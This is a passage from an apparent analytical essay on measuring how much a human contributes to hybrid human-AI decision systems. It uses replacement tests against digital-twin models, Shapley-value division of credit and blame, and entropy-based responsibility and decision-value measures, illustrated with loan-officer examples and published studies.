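| 6 polygraph interpreters judging whether people were truthful | −0.06 |
| 16 agency managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed | −0.08 |

The two sets of loan officers did slightly worse than their models, but this isn't enough to predict how a particular officer would do. Many of these tasks used written profiles, so people again couldn't find out more. Kaufmann and Wittmann also left out studies in which people learned how accurate they had been, arguing that decision-makers seldom get such feedback in real life. A loan officer who sees which of her loans go bad might improve in ways these studies could not detect.

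Extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied judges who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at liberty. They trained one program to predict how defendants would behave and another to predict what the judges would decide. The second program led them to suspect that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. A judge might, for example, read too much into a defendant's manner in court. The judge would then have information the model lacked and be hard to imitate from the case file, but might decide better without that information.

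The same could be true of the officer in the Informed hybrid. Her 80 unpredicted answers show that she either draws on something the model lacks or is inconsistent, but they don't show that she is right. To find out, the tester needs to know how the loans turned out, and one way to do this is to use the record of her intentions described in the last section. Even then, accuracy at predicting one outcome may be the wrong standard. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care about more than the outcome the program predicts, so a judge who departs from its advice isn't necessarily making a mistake.

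### How well programs imitate individuals now

A language model can imitate a person on questions that nobody has reduced to scores. Researchers call such an imitation a digital twin. They usually make one by giving the model a long record of a person's answers and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) is the largest test of individual twins to date. Its 19 studies cover 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share an article or apply for a job. The 1,784 participants had each already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and the twins received those answers. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a seven-point scale,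 answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the language model answering as a generic person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, sex and political party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
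| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were barely more accurate than the generic person, and no more accurate than personas built from 14 facts. Their correlation was clearly higher than that of either, though 0.20 is still low. The two measures can differ because twins may get the order of people right but the level wrong. Suppose two people of similar age and background rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while the fuller twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so both pairs are equally accurate, but only the fuller pair shows which person feels less in control.

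The 2024 version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues) reports a much more encouraging figure, 85%. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right.

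In the current version of the study, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, and the best simulations, which used both interviews and other survey answers, matched 72.8%, for a ratio of 92%. But a program that gives everyone the most common answer to each question matches 59.3%, for a ratio of 75%. The simulations closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. This is still an achievement, but in games played for money, the simulations were no better than predicting the average choice.

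Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show that such ratios can mislead. They looked at an earlier test of twins on the same pool of people that Peng and colleagues used. The twins reached 89.0% of the participants' own consistency, but simply predicting the average human answer to each question reached 92.6%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires, where a low average error can come from predicting how people usually score.

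Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and measured how well the twins predicted each person's difference from that average. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the best twins explained 4.4% of this variation. The figure fell below 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions between participants, so the twins had captured a small amount of information specific to each person.

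Results also depend on the data and the questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and reached a correlation of 0.59, three times the figure in the American studies. The survey covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, which may be easier to infer from one another than reactions to an unfamiliar product are.

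Most digital twins in these studies have to answer unfamiliar questions, whereas a model of the human in a hybrid, such as a loan officer, can train on thousands of her past loan decisions, which should make her much easier to imitate. Ahn and colleagues found that in one of their datasets, a language model explained 5.3% of the variation between people, while a simple regression trained on other people's answers to the same questions explained 15.4%. A low score for digital twins in general is therefore weak evidence that a particular operator is hard to replace.

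### A weak model or an inconsistent person

A model may fail to reproduce a person's answer because the person used information the model lacks, because the model is too weak to learn how the person uses information that both have, or because the person might have answered differently on another day. Only the first two reasons involve something stable about the person, and a better model could remove the second.

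To measure inconsistency, the tester asks the person to decide the same cases again. The share of answers that stay the same, called test-retest agreement, is the right standard for judging a model of that person, because no model can be expected to predict random changes of mind. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, built this check into the dataset behind the American twins by repeating 88 questions in a final round, at least two weeks after people first answered them.

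Ahn and colleagues used those repeated answers to split the differences between people into a stable part, 61.2% of the variation, and noise, 38.8%, so no model could explain more than 61.2%. The twins explained 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum, so human inconsistency can't account for most of their failure. The twins did far better on questions about government policy than on other topics, perhaps because their records contained more that was relevant to policy. The researchers couldn't tell whether the records lacked information relevant to the other topics or the language model failed to use it.

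In a hybrid, the tester can return old files to the officer's queue a few weeks later, with the names changed so that she doesn't remember them. The officer in the Informed hybrid must also get the same outside facts as before, because if an employer tells her something different the second time, a changed answer isn't inconsistency.

For yes-or-no answers, a perfect model can sometimes agree with a person more often than the person agrees with herself. Suppose the officer gives her usual answer to any case with probability *a*. She repeats an answer if she gives her usual one both times or the unusual one both times:

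test-retest agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If *a* is 0.9, she repeats 82% of her answers, but a model that always gives her usual answer agrees with her 90% of the time, because only her answers vary by chance. If she is instead inconsistent only in a few cases, which she decides at random, no model can be expected to agree with her more than 82% of the time. The true ceiling is between these two figures.

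Suppose the officer in the Informed hybrid repeats 164 of her 200 answers, or 82%. The best possible model would then match between 164 and 180 of them. The actual model matches 120, so between 44 and 60 of the 80 changed decisions reflect something stable about her that the model missed. The other 20 to 36 come from her inconsistency, which would be a poor reason to call her irreplaceable. If she repeated only about 120 answers, the model might already be as good as possible.

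The tester still has to find out whether the stable part comes from missing facts or a weak model. One way is to give the model the officer's notes. If it then matches 170 answers, she was contributing the facts in the notes, and a program could have done the rest. Another way is to try several stronger models on the original file. If none matches more than 120, missing facts are the more likely explanation, though an untried model might still do better.

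The result of a replacement test therefore depends on when the tester runs it and with which model. Park and colleagues found that, given surveys and interviews from the same people, GPT-4o reached 86% of the participants' own consistency and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92%. But when Peng and colleagues tried newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

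A successful imitation is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a model reproduces 195 of an officer's 200 answers on held-out cases, with no leaks and with simple baselines scoring low, a program could have supplied those answers, and later advances in AI can't change that. But if it reproduces only 120, a better model might reproduce 160 the following year even if the officer hasn't changed. An auditor who reports the second result should name the model, its training data and the date, give the officer's test-retest agreement, and repeat the test when better models appear.

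## Dividing credit between human and AI with the Shapley value

The tests so far show whether the human input changes anything. An employer setting a bonus, or a regulator who grants hybrid status only above some minimum human share, also needs to know how much of the result the person produced. That question has several reasonable answers when two parts work together. In Lunar Lander, the noisy simulated pilot landed correctly in 20.7% of flights alone, the copilot in 27.0% with a pilot that did nothing, and the two together in 68.0%. The separate success rates add up to only 47.7 points. Removing the pilot from the pair lowers the success rate by 41.0 points and removing the copilot lowers it by 47.3. Those two drops add up to 88.3 points, more than the pair's whole success rate.

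In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a result. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the result, averaged over every order in which the parts could join.

### The conditions and the formula

Let *v*(*S*) be the score that a group of parts *S* achieves with all other parts absent. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) lists the four conditions that Shapley wanted a fair division to meet.

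| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the joint score, minus whatever the system scores with every part absent |
| Symmetry | Two parts that add the same amount to every group get the same share |
| Dummy | A part that adds nothing to any group gets nothing |
| Additivity | If the score is the sum of two scores, such as profit from mortgages and profit from car loans, a part's share of the total is the sum of its two shares |

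Shapley proved that only one formula meets all four. With *n* parts, the share of part *j* is

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in the group. The fraction with factorials is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *j*.

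A hybrid with one human part *H* and one AI part *A* has only two orders. If the person joins first, they add *v*(*H*) − *v*(∅), where ∅ means that neither part is present. If the AI joins first, the person adds *v*(*HA*) − *v*(*A*). Each order gets a weight of one half, so

human's share = ½[*v*(*H*) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(*HA*) − *v*(*A*)]

AI's share = ½[*v*(*A*) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(*HA*) − *v*(*H*)]

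A removal test with the AI left running measures only the second bracket of the human's share. The difference between the two brackets is the interaction:

interaction = *v*(*HA*) − *v*(*H*) − *v*(*A*) + *v*(∅)

The interaction is positive when the parts achieve more together than their separate scores would suggest, and negative when their abilities overlap. Each part's share is what it adds when it joins first, plus half of the interaction. Both shares include the same half, so subtracting the AI's share from the human's leaves *v*(*H*) − *v*(*A*). With two parts, the one that does better alone therefore always gets more credit, regardless of how they work together.

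### Splitting the Lunar Lander scores

Yoneda and colleagues published success rates for these flights but did not divide the credit. The shares in this table come from applying the formula to their rates. An absent human here means a pilot that does nothing. That pilot never landed correctly without the copilot, so *v*(∅) is 0. Its success rate with the copilot gives *v*(*A*), which is 27.00.

| Pilot | Alone | With copilot | Pilot's share | Copilot's share | Interaction |
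|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20.67 | 68.00 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| Laggy | 21.33 | 75.00 | 34.7 | 40.3 | 26.7 |
| Expert | 77.67 | 78.67 | 64.7 | 14.0 | −26.0 |
| 17 people | 1.76 | 32.35 | 3.6 | 28.8 | 3.6 |

The noisy pilot's share is ½(20.67) + ½(68.00 − 27.00), or 30.8 points. Its interaction with the copilot is positive because the pilot had the landing location and the copilot had the skill to fly. The expert had both, so its interaction with the copilot is negative. The copilot still gets 14.0 points when paired with the expert, although adding it raised the success rate by only one point.

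These shares are calculated from rates that have sampling error, so the shares have it too. The noisy pilot's share and its copilot's differ by 6.3 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so 300 flights per condition are too few to show which of them contributed more.

The figures for the 17 people assume that their copilot had the same setting as in the simulated flights. If it did, the people earned about a ninth of the joint score. They also played Lunar Reacher, where the craft must reach a point above the ground instead of landing. They succeeded in 17.1% of flights alone and 34.7% with the copilot, while the do-nothing pilot succeeded in 19.7% with the copilot. The Shapley value splits the joint score almost evenly, with 16.1 points for the people and 18.7 for the copilot. A person's share in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict their share in another, even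 with the same kind of assistant.

### Two results that look wrong

Suppose a person alone decides 90% of cases correctly, the AI alone also gets 90%, the two together get 90%, and a system with neither gets 0. The Shapley value gives the person and the AI 45 points each, ½(90) + ½(0), even though removing the person would leave accuracy at 90%.

It could also switch off the AI without losing a point. If each part got zero because the other could do the work alone, neither would get credit for 90 points that at least one of them must have produced. The Shapley value divides the difference between having both parts and having neither, so 45 each is a sensible way to assign credit for past results. A firm deciding whether to keep paying the person needs *v*(*HA*) − *v*(*A*) instead, which is zero.

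Redundancy also makes it easy to credit someone the system ignores. In the Idle hybrid, the person's recorded answers might be right 90% of the time. A tester who scored those answers and entered 90 as *v*(*H*) would award the person 45 points for input the system never used. The correct *v*(*H*) is the score of the actual system with its AI switched off. The Idle hybrid would then issue no decisions and score 0, so the person would get no credit, as the dummy condition requires.

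In the Switch hybrid, where the person only presses a button to confirm the AI's decision, her share of the credit depends on the baseline, meaning whatever stands in for an absent part. Suppose the hybrid scores 80, and a decision that never goes out counts as wrong. With no AI there is nothing to confirm, and with no person nothing goes out, so *v*(*H*), *v*(*A*) and *v*(∅) are all 0. The person gets ½(0) + ½(80), or 40 points. But if the system confirms automatically when she is absent, *v*(*A*) rises to 80 and her share falls to ½(0) + ½(80 − 80), or zero, even though she did the same thing in both cases.

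### How the baseline decides the answer

The baseline matters for the other hybrids too. Suppose all four score 80, and that the Predictable and Informed hybrids still pass the person her 200 cases when the AI is absent. She gets 160 of the 200 right, and the AI's guesses would get 100 right. A model of her gets about 160 right in the Predictable hybrid and 110 in the Informed one. The person's share is then:

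| What happens when the human is absent | Idle | Switch | Predictable | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system waits for her input | 0 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| The system sends out the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| A model of the person answers | 0 | 0 | About 0 | 5 |

Each row uses one of the earlier tests to divide credit. A firm that wanted a high human share would choose the baseline in which the system waits, while one that wanted to avoid paying its staff a bonus would choose the baseline that uses the model. Whoever commissions the calculation therefore has to fix the baseline before seeing the results. A reasonable default is what the firm would actually do if the person left.

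Real systems show the same sensitivity. In Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task, the expert scored 99.0% alone and 94.7% with the copilot. The expert's share is 76.5 points and the copilot's is 18.2 if zeros replace an absent pilot's commands, but the shares are 88.7 and 6.0 if random commands replace them.

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) compared three ways to stand in for an absent agent when calculating Shapley values: doing nothing, moving at random, or copying another agent's actions. The test used Harvest, a game in which six AI agents gather apples from trees that stop producing if picked bare. The team's total reward was about 450. Agents' shares under copying differed by an average of 73.1 points from their shares under doing nothing, and by 20.5 from their shares under moving at random. The researchers preferred doing nothing, because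 an agent acting without purpose could destroy trees and lower everyone's score.

One finding from Harvest was in fact confirmed by a direct test. With doing nothing as the baseline, one of the six agents had a share close to zero, and when Heuillet and colleagues removed that agent from the game entirely, the team's reward stayed at about 450.

### Dividing the human into several parts

A person can contribute to a hybrid in several ways, such as choosing its goal, doing some of the work and vetoing bad decisions. Suppose a drone delivery needs the right choice of house and a pilot. Only the person can choose the house, but either the person or the AI can fly the drone. A successful delivery scores 100, and the credit is divided among four parts, which are the person's choice of goal, flying and veto, and the AI's flying.

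If the veto never makes a difference, it gets zero points and can be left out of the calculation. The other three parts can be added in six different orders. The choice of house completes the delivery in four of them, the person's flying in one and the AI's flying in one. Choosing the house therefore gets 66.7 points and each pilot gets 16.7. The human total is 83.3, even if the AI flew every delivery, because the person could have flown instead. If the person can't fly, the choice of house and the AI's flying are both essential and get 50 each.

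The veto's Shapley value of zero depends on which cases were sampled. A veto is valuable when the AI is about to do something harmful, so a trial without such cases can't measure its worth.

The person's total credit also depends on how many parts the tester divides the person into. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the inputs of a predictive model, where adding an exact copy of one input changes every share. The same happens in a hybrid where the person alone, the AI alone and the two together all score 90.

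| How the tester lists the person | Person's total | AI |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 45 | 45 |
| Two parts, such as typing and speech, either of which is enough | 60 | 30 |
| Two parts, such as an answer and a signature, both of which are needed | 30 | 60 |

A firm could raise its human share by a third by counting a second keyboard as a separate part. One remedy is an extension of the Shapley value that Guillermo Owen published in 1977 for players who belong to fixed groups. It uses only orders in which a group's members join consecutively, so the person's total stays at 45 no matter how many parts the tester lists.

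With *n* parts, there are 2ⁿ combinations to test, or 16 for the four parts of the drone example and 1,024 for ten parts. Ten parts can be added in more than 3.6 million orders. The usual shortcut is to draw some orders at random, add the parts one at a time in each order, record how much each part contributes, and average each part's contributions.

Heuillet and colleagues checked a similar shortcut in a game where three predators chase a prey. For each predator, they drew 1,000 random groups and played one game with the predator and one without. The estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. When the predators had different speeds, the error was about 8% for the two faster ones and 53% for the slowest, whose true value was so close to zero that even a tiny error was a large percentage of it. The same number of samples took about ten hours on a desktop computer in the game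 Harvest with five agents. With a real person in the hybrid, thousands of runs could take months, so it is usually better to keep the list of human parts short.

### Simulated clinicians and teams of language models

In many hybrids, a decision affects the outcome partly through how the human and the AI later respond to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommended one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician either accepted it or chose another. Treatment succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or left hospital earlier.

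The researchers examined every decision in 600 failed treatments to see whether a different choice would have saved the patient. They kept 8,728 alternatives that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. They then split each effect into the part that came through later decisions and the part that came directly through the patient's condition. In one case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Later decisions by the clinician and the AI accounted for 45.6% of that effect, and the patient's condition accounted for the other 54.4%.

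To divide the effect of later decisions between the clinician and the AI, the team first let only one of them respond to the change while the other repeated their original actions. The two effects did not add up to the total, and the discrepancy reached 95% in some cases. Shapley shares always added up to the total. The clinician's share also fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and it correctly reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. However, the simulation specified exactly how the clinician and the patient would have behaved in situations that never occurred. In a real hospital, a tester would have to assume or estimate this.

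Teams of language models raise the same problem, and researchers can rerun them more easily than teams that include people. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, July 2026) describes a method that needs no reruns. A language model reads the record of one completed task and traces each point in the final answer back to the earlier messages that support it. The method then works out which sets of agents would have been enough to support each point, and divides the credit for that point with the Shapley formula.

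They tested it on 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three AI agents working on separate parts of the problem. For reference, they calculated the exact Shapley value by scoring every possible subset of the team. In the table, rank agreement is 1 when a method orders the agents as the reference does.

| Method | Rank agreement | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.000 | 0 | 95.9 |
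| Tracing one record | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Asking a language model to judge overall | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

Tracing needed 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation and matched its results much more closely than removal did. This was a favourable setting, because the agents did not build on one another's answers. Four more complicated kinds of team, with 50 cases each, had no exact value to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues planted false statements in each agent's output and measured how far the team's score fell. Errors planted in the output of agents with larger shares of the credit tended to lower the score more, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for moderate and severe errors and 0.61 for mild ones.

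Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it underrated agents that duplicated each other's work, as in the example where both parts score 90. The researchers also found agents that contributed little content but could ruin the result if they failed. The person in the Switch hybrid is in a similar position.

None of these teams included a person. The method could in principle be applied to the log of a hybrid whose human part types messages, with much less work than a full trial. But if a loan officer writes that an applicant's income looks unstable and the same reason later appears in the AI's decision, the method may credit the officer even if the AI would have reached that conclusion from the file alone. An auditor would still have to rerun some cases without the officer's message.

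### Objections to the formula

Kumar and colleagues wrote about explaining the predictions of models, but several of their objections also apply to dividing credit in teams. They question the additivity condition, which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient, because adding two games together often has no clear meaning. A defender of the Shapley value doesn't need this condition, because the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the same formula follows from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a part's share depend only on what it adds to each group and never fall when those additions grow.

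Another objection is that when the score is zero unless every part is present, the formula divides the credit equally, whatever each part did. If a lawyer spends a month on a court filing and an AI adds a reference number without which the court would reject it, each gets half. A defender can reply that the filing would have failed if either had been missing, so no comparison of results could separate their contributions. Someone who wants to reward effort or skill has to measure those directly.

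Kumar and colleagues also see a dilemma in how to represent a missing input. Filling the gap with arbitrary values may create combinations that were absent from the model's training data, and the model's behaviour on those means little. Filling it with realistic values requires another model of how the inputs are related, and can give credit to an input that the system doesn't use. The problem is smaller for hybrids, because a tester can often switch off a whole part and watch what the real system does. It still exists, as shown by the Lunar Lander copilots whose solo success rate depended on their training partner.

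*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input irrelevant to a particular prediction can get a positive share while a relevant one gets zero. The dummy condition doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees zero credit to a part that makes no difference in any combination. A part that matters in some combinations can still get credit for a decision it didn't affect. This is a reason to calculate a hybrid's shares over many cases rather than use them to explain why one applicant was refused.

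The average may also not help answer any practical question. The expert pilot's 64.7 points in Lunar Lander are the average of the 77.7 points it adds to an idle system and the 51.7 it adds to the copilot. No change to the system would raise or lower the success rate by 64.7 points. Testers should therefore publish the four scores, *v*(∅), *v*(*H*), *v*(*A*) and *v*(*HA*), next to the shares, so that readers can calculate the comparison they need.

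### From credit to blame

The same formula can divide blame for a bad result. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start with an example in which 100 fishermen share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. No fisherman could have changed this by holding back alone, so a removal test on any one of them would find no effect, even though together they are clearly to blame.

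Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blame of a group before dividing it. A group's blame is the amount by which it could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, discounted for the cost of doing so:

group's blame = reduction in probability × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

where *N* sets how much cost counts as an excuse. If the fishermen had no common language, coordination would have been very expensive and the blame would be small. The Shapley value then divides the blame of the whole group among its members. In another of their examples, five of a committee's seven members vote against a bill that all of them want to pass, and it fails. On one set of assumptions the group's blame is 0.39, and a member for whom changing her vote would have cost 2,000 bears 0.073 of it. If the cost had been only 500, she would bear 0.120.

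This suits a hybrid in which the human and the AI both approve a fraudulent payment and either approval would have been enough to release it. Neither can escape blame on the grounds that the other's approval was sufficient. (The section on wrong answers returns to cases with a backup cause.) Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge an objection to dividing blame at all. In 1968 the philosopher D. E. Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each. Someone who accepts this would reject the efficiency condition, because some of the blame would belong to the group but to none of its members.

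Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that Shapley-based methods tend to blame whoever contributes most. They cite Kumar and colleagues, although that paper is about model inputs, not blame. For example, if an AI decides 800 cases and gets 40 wrong, while a person decides 200 and gets 10 wrong, both have an error rate of 5%. But dividing the 50 errors by who made them gives the AI four times as much blame because it decided four times as many cases.

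Their alternative sorts errors instead of averaging contributions. An error is avoidable if a human deciding alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. The AI and whoever designed the mechanism that refers cases to people are responsible for all avoidable errors, and for inevitable errors in cases the AI did not refer. The human is responsible only for inevitable errors in cases the AI referred. In a trial on chest X-rays, a second, stronger image-recognition program took the place of the doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable but not referred, and 2 were inevitable and referred, so the simulated doctor was responsible for only 2. These numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real doctors.

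Sorting errors shows who should have acted differently, but it assigns the AI blame even for the 83 errors that asking for help would not have prevented. It also gives the AI and the designer joint responsibility with no rule for dividing it between them.

A defender of the Shapley value can answer that the objection applies to the choice of score. The score can measure how far each part fell short of the best it could have done, instead of counting all errors. If nobody could have got below a 5% error rate, neither the AI nor the person in the example gets any blame, however many cases each decided. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the sepsis study, uses such a score.

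The same paper proves that no method can meet the efficiency, symmetry and dummy conditions and also guarantee that an agent never gets more blame for performing better while the others stay the same. Suppose the best possible result in a clinic is 100. With the clinic's current, flawed AI, a clinician who accepts every recommendation gets 60, one who rejects every recommendation gets 70, and one who picks out the bad ones gets 80. With a perfect AI, accepting everything would give 100 and rejecting everything would still give 70.

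| Clinician's policy | Result | Clinician's Shapley blame | AI's Shapley blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 | ½(80 − 60) + ½(100 − 100) = 10 | 30 |
| Rejects everything | 70 | ½(80 − 70) + ½(100 − 70) = 20 | 10 |

When the clinician switches from accepting the AI's advice to rejecting it, patients' results improve by 10 points, but the clinician's blame doubles. The blame rises because the new policy would reject the advice of a perfect AI, which the clinic doesn't have. A clinician who knew the formula would have a reason to keep accepting bad advice.

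Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation to reduce this problem. For every possible group, the method divides the improvement the group could have made equally among the members who matter, then averages over groups. In the clinic, the clinician's blame would fall from 13.3 to 8.3 after the switch, as it should. But the method distributes only 33.3 of the 40 lost points before the switch and 13.3 of the 30 after it, and assigns the rest to nobody. The Banzhaf index, another well-known formula, doesn't help with a hybrid of one human part and one AI part, because it gives the same answer as the Shapley value when there are only two parts.

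## Measuring how predictable the human contribution is

A model's error count is hard to compare between people, because some people's decisions are easy to predict without any information about the cases. If a loan officer approves 95% of applicants, for example, a model that always predicts approval will be right 95% of the time. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, corrects for this.

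### Entropy and conditional entropy

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a result before anyone sees it, measured in bits. For a result with two possibilities, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has only 0.29 bits, because the result is rarely surprising, and a coin with two heads has none.

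Conditional entropy, written *H*(*Z* | *Y*), is the average uncertainty that someone who knows *Y* still has about *Z*. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out heads or tails. If the friend always tells the truth, no uncertainty about the toss remains. If the friend calls at random, the full 1 bit remains. If the friend is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain.

Each decision by the officer who approves 95% of applicants has 0.29 bits of entropy. A program that always predicts approval doesn't reduce that entropy. Dividing the remaining entropy by the original therefore gives 1, the value for someone completely unpredictable, even though the program is right 95% of the time.

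### The responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use this ratio to measure a person's share in a system's decisions, *Z*:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | everything the automated part knows and does) / *H*(*Z*)

"Everything" covers the data the automated part takes in, its analysis of them and the action it selects. The score is 0 if these completely determine the decision and 1 if the decision is unrelated to any of them. Responsibility here means a causal share, not blame.

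Each of the four invented hybrids approves 500 of 1,000 applications, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit and the score equals the conditional entropy. The Idle and Switch hybrids always issue the AI's answer, so both score 0. The confirm button made the Switch hybrid look very dependent on its operator in the removal test, but the button doesn't raise this score because the operator always presses it.

In the Predictable and Informed hybrids, the AI's outputs settle 800 cases. In the other 200, the AI's guess agrees with the officer only half the time, so it says nothing about her answer and 1 bit remains. If the tester conditions only on the AI's outputs, both hybrids score

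0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

### Choosing what to condition on

The full formula also treats the AI's data, here the loan file, as known. The tester therefore needs something that predicts the officer's decisions on new files, and the imitation model from the replacement test can do this. Her past decisions alone aren't enough, because every file is different and with only one decision per file, anybody's record would look perfectly predictable. The table assumes that no better predictor is available and that the model errs equally often in both directions.

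| Hybrid | Answers the model matches | Bits left per unsure case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 195 of 200 | 0.169 | 0.034 |
| Informed | 120 of 200 | 0.971 | 0.194 |

The Predictable hybrid loses five sixths of its score, while the Informed hybrid loses almost nothing. A model that is right 60% of the time removes only 3% of the uncertainty about a fair coin. Both scores are upper limits because a better model would lower them.

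Conditioning only on the AI's outputs credits the officer with everything the AI left undecided. By that standard a predictable officer counts as much as an informed one, because the system did need her answers. Conditioning on the file as well takes away whatever somebody could have worked out from it, even if no program in the hybrid did so. The first score describes the system as built, and the second describes what she adds to the information already in it. (Which of them a rule should care about is a question for a later section.)

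Douer and Meyer use both versions. Their general formula includes the data, but when they apply it to a weapon that classifies targets and prompts a person to decide whether to fire, they condition only on the weapon's classification, "target" or "noise". An auditor who reports a score without saying what it was conditioned on therefore leaves out the most important assumption.

The tester could also condition on the officer's notes. If the model then matched 170 of the Informed officer's answers, her score would fall to 0.122. If the tester conditioned on everything she knew and how she used it, the score would measure only her inconsistency.

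### Noise counts as a contribution

Suppose a third officer decides her 200 unsure cases by flipping a coin. No model can predict the coin, so she scores 0.20 however much information the tester conditions on. Her score is slightly higher than the 0.194 of the officer who phones employers, and six times the Predictable officer's. Unpredictable decisions score high whether they come from knowledge or from chance, so a firm could get a high score by telling its staff to answer at random.

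Noise in the AI can have the same effect. Douer and Meyer assume that the system adds no noise, so any variation in the decisions that the automated part doesn't explain must come from the person. Suppose a tester has no log of the Idle hybrid's AI answers and reruns the AI to recover them. If the rerun differs from the original on 4% of cases, the Idle hybrid can score up to 0.24, which is higher than any of the three officers' scores, even though nobody uses its human's input. A tester should use logged answers, or measure the noise floor and treat any score near it as zero.

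A related measure has the same weakness. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes dividing the information shared by a person's input and the finished text by the total information in the text. If the text contains 1,000 bits of surprise for a reader who hasn't seen the prompt, and 700 for one who has, the human contribution is 30%. Unlike with the responsibility measure, a person gets full credit for a prompt that a program could have predicted. But they would also get credit for a prompt of random words, provided the AI wrote about those words.

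### Decision value

The remedy is to ask how much the person's answers could improve the results. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal has gone with each outcome and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. Let *R*(*S*) be that decision-maker's average payoff when given the signals *S*. The decision value of the human's answers is then

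*R*(AI's signal and human's answers) − *R*(AI's signal)

As in the section on Shapley values, suppose the Predictable and Informed officers each get 160 of their 200 cases right, and the AI's guesses are right in 100. A model of the Predictable officer also gets about 160 right, and a model of the Informed officer gets 110. If each correct decision is worth one point and nothing else in the file predicts repayment better than these models do, the measures compare as follows.

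| Measure | Predictable | Informed | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, given the AI's outputs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Responsibility, given the file as well | 0.034 | 0.194 | 0.20 |
| Decision value beyond the AI's outputs | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Decision value beyond the file | About 0 | 50 | 0 |

The coin-flipper now scores zero, because a coin flip carries no information about who will repay. The choice of what to condition on matters as much as before for the Predictable officer.

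Decision value measures how much a person's answers would help an ideal user, so the tester still needs one of the earlier tests to find out whether the real system uses them. Unlike the responsibility measure, decision value also requires the tester to know the right answers.

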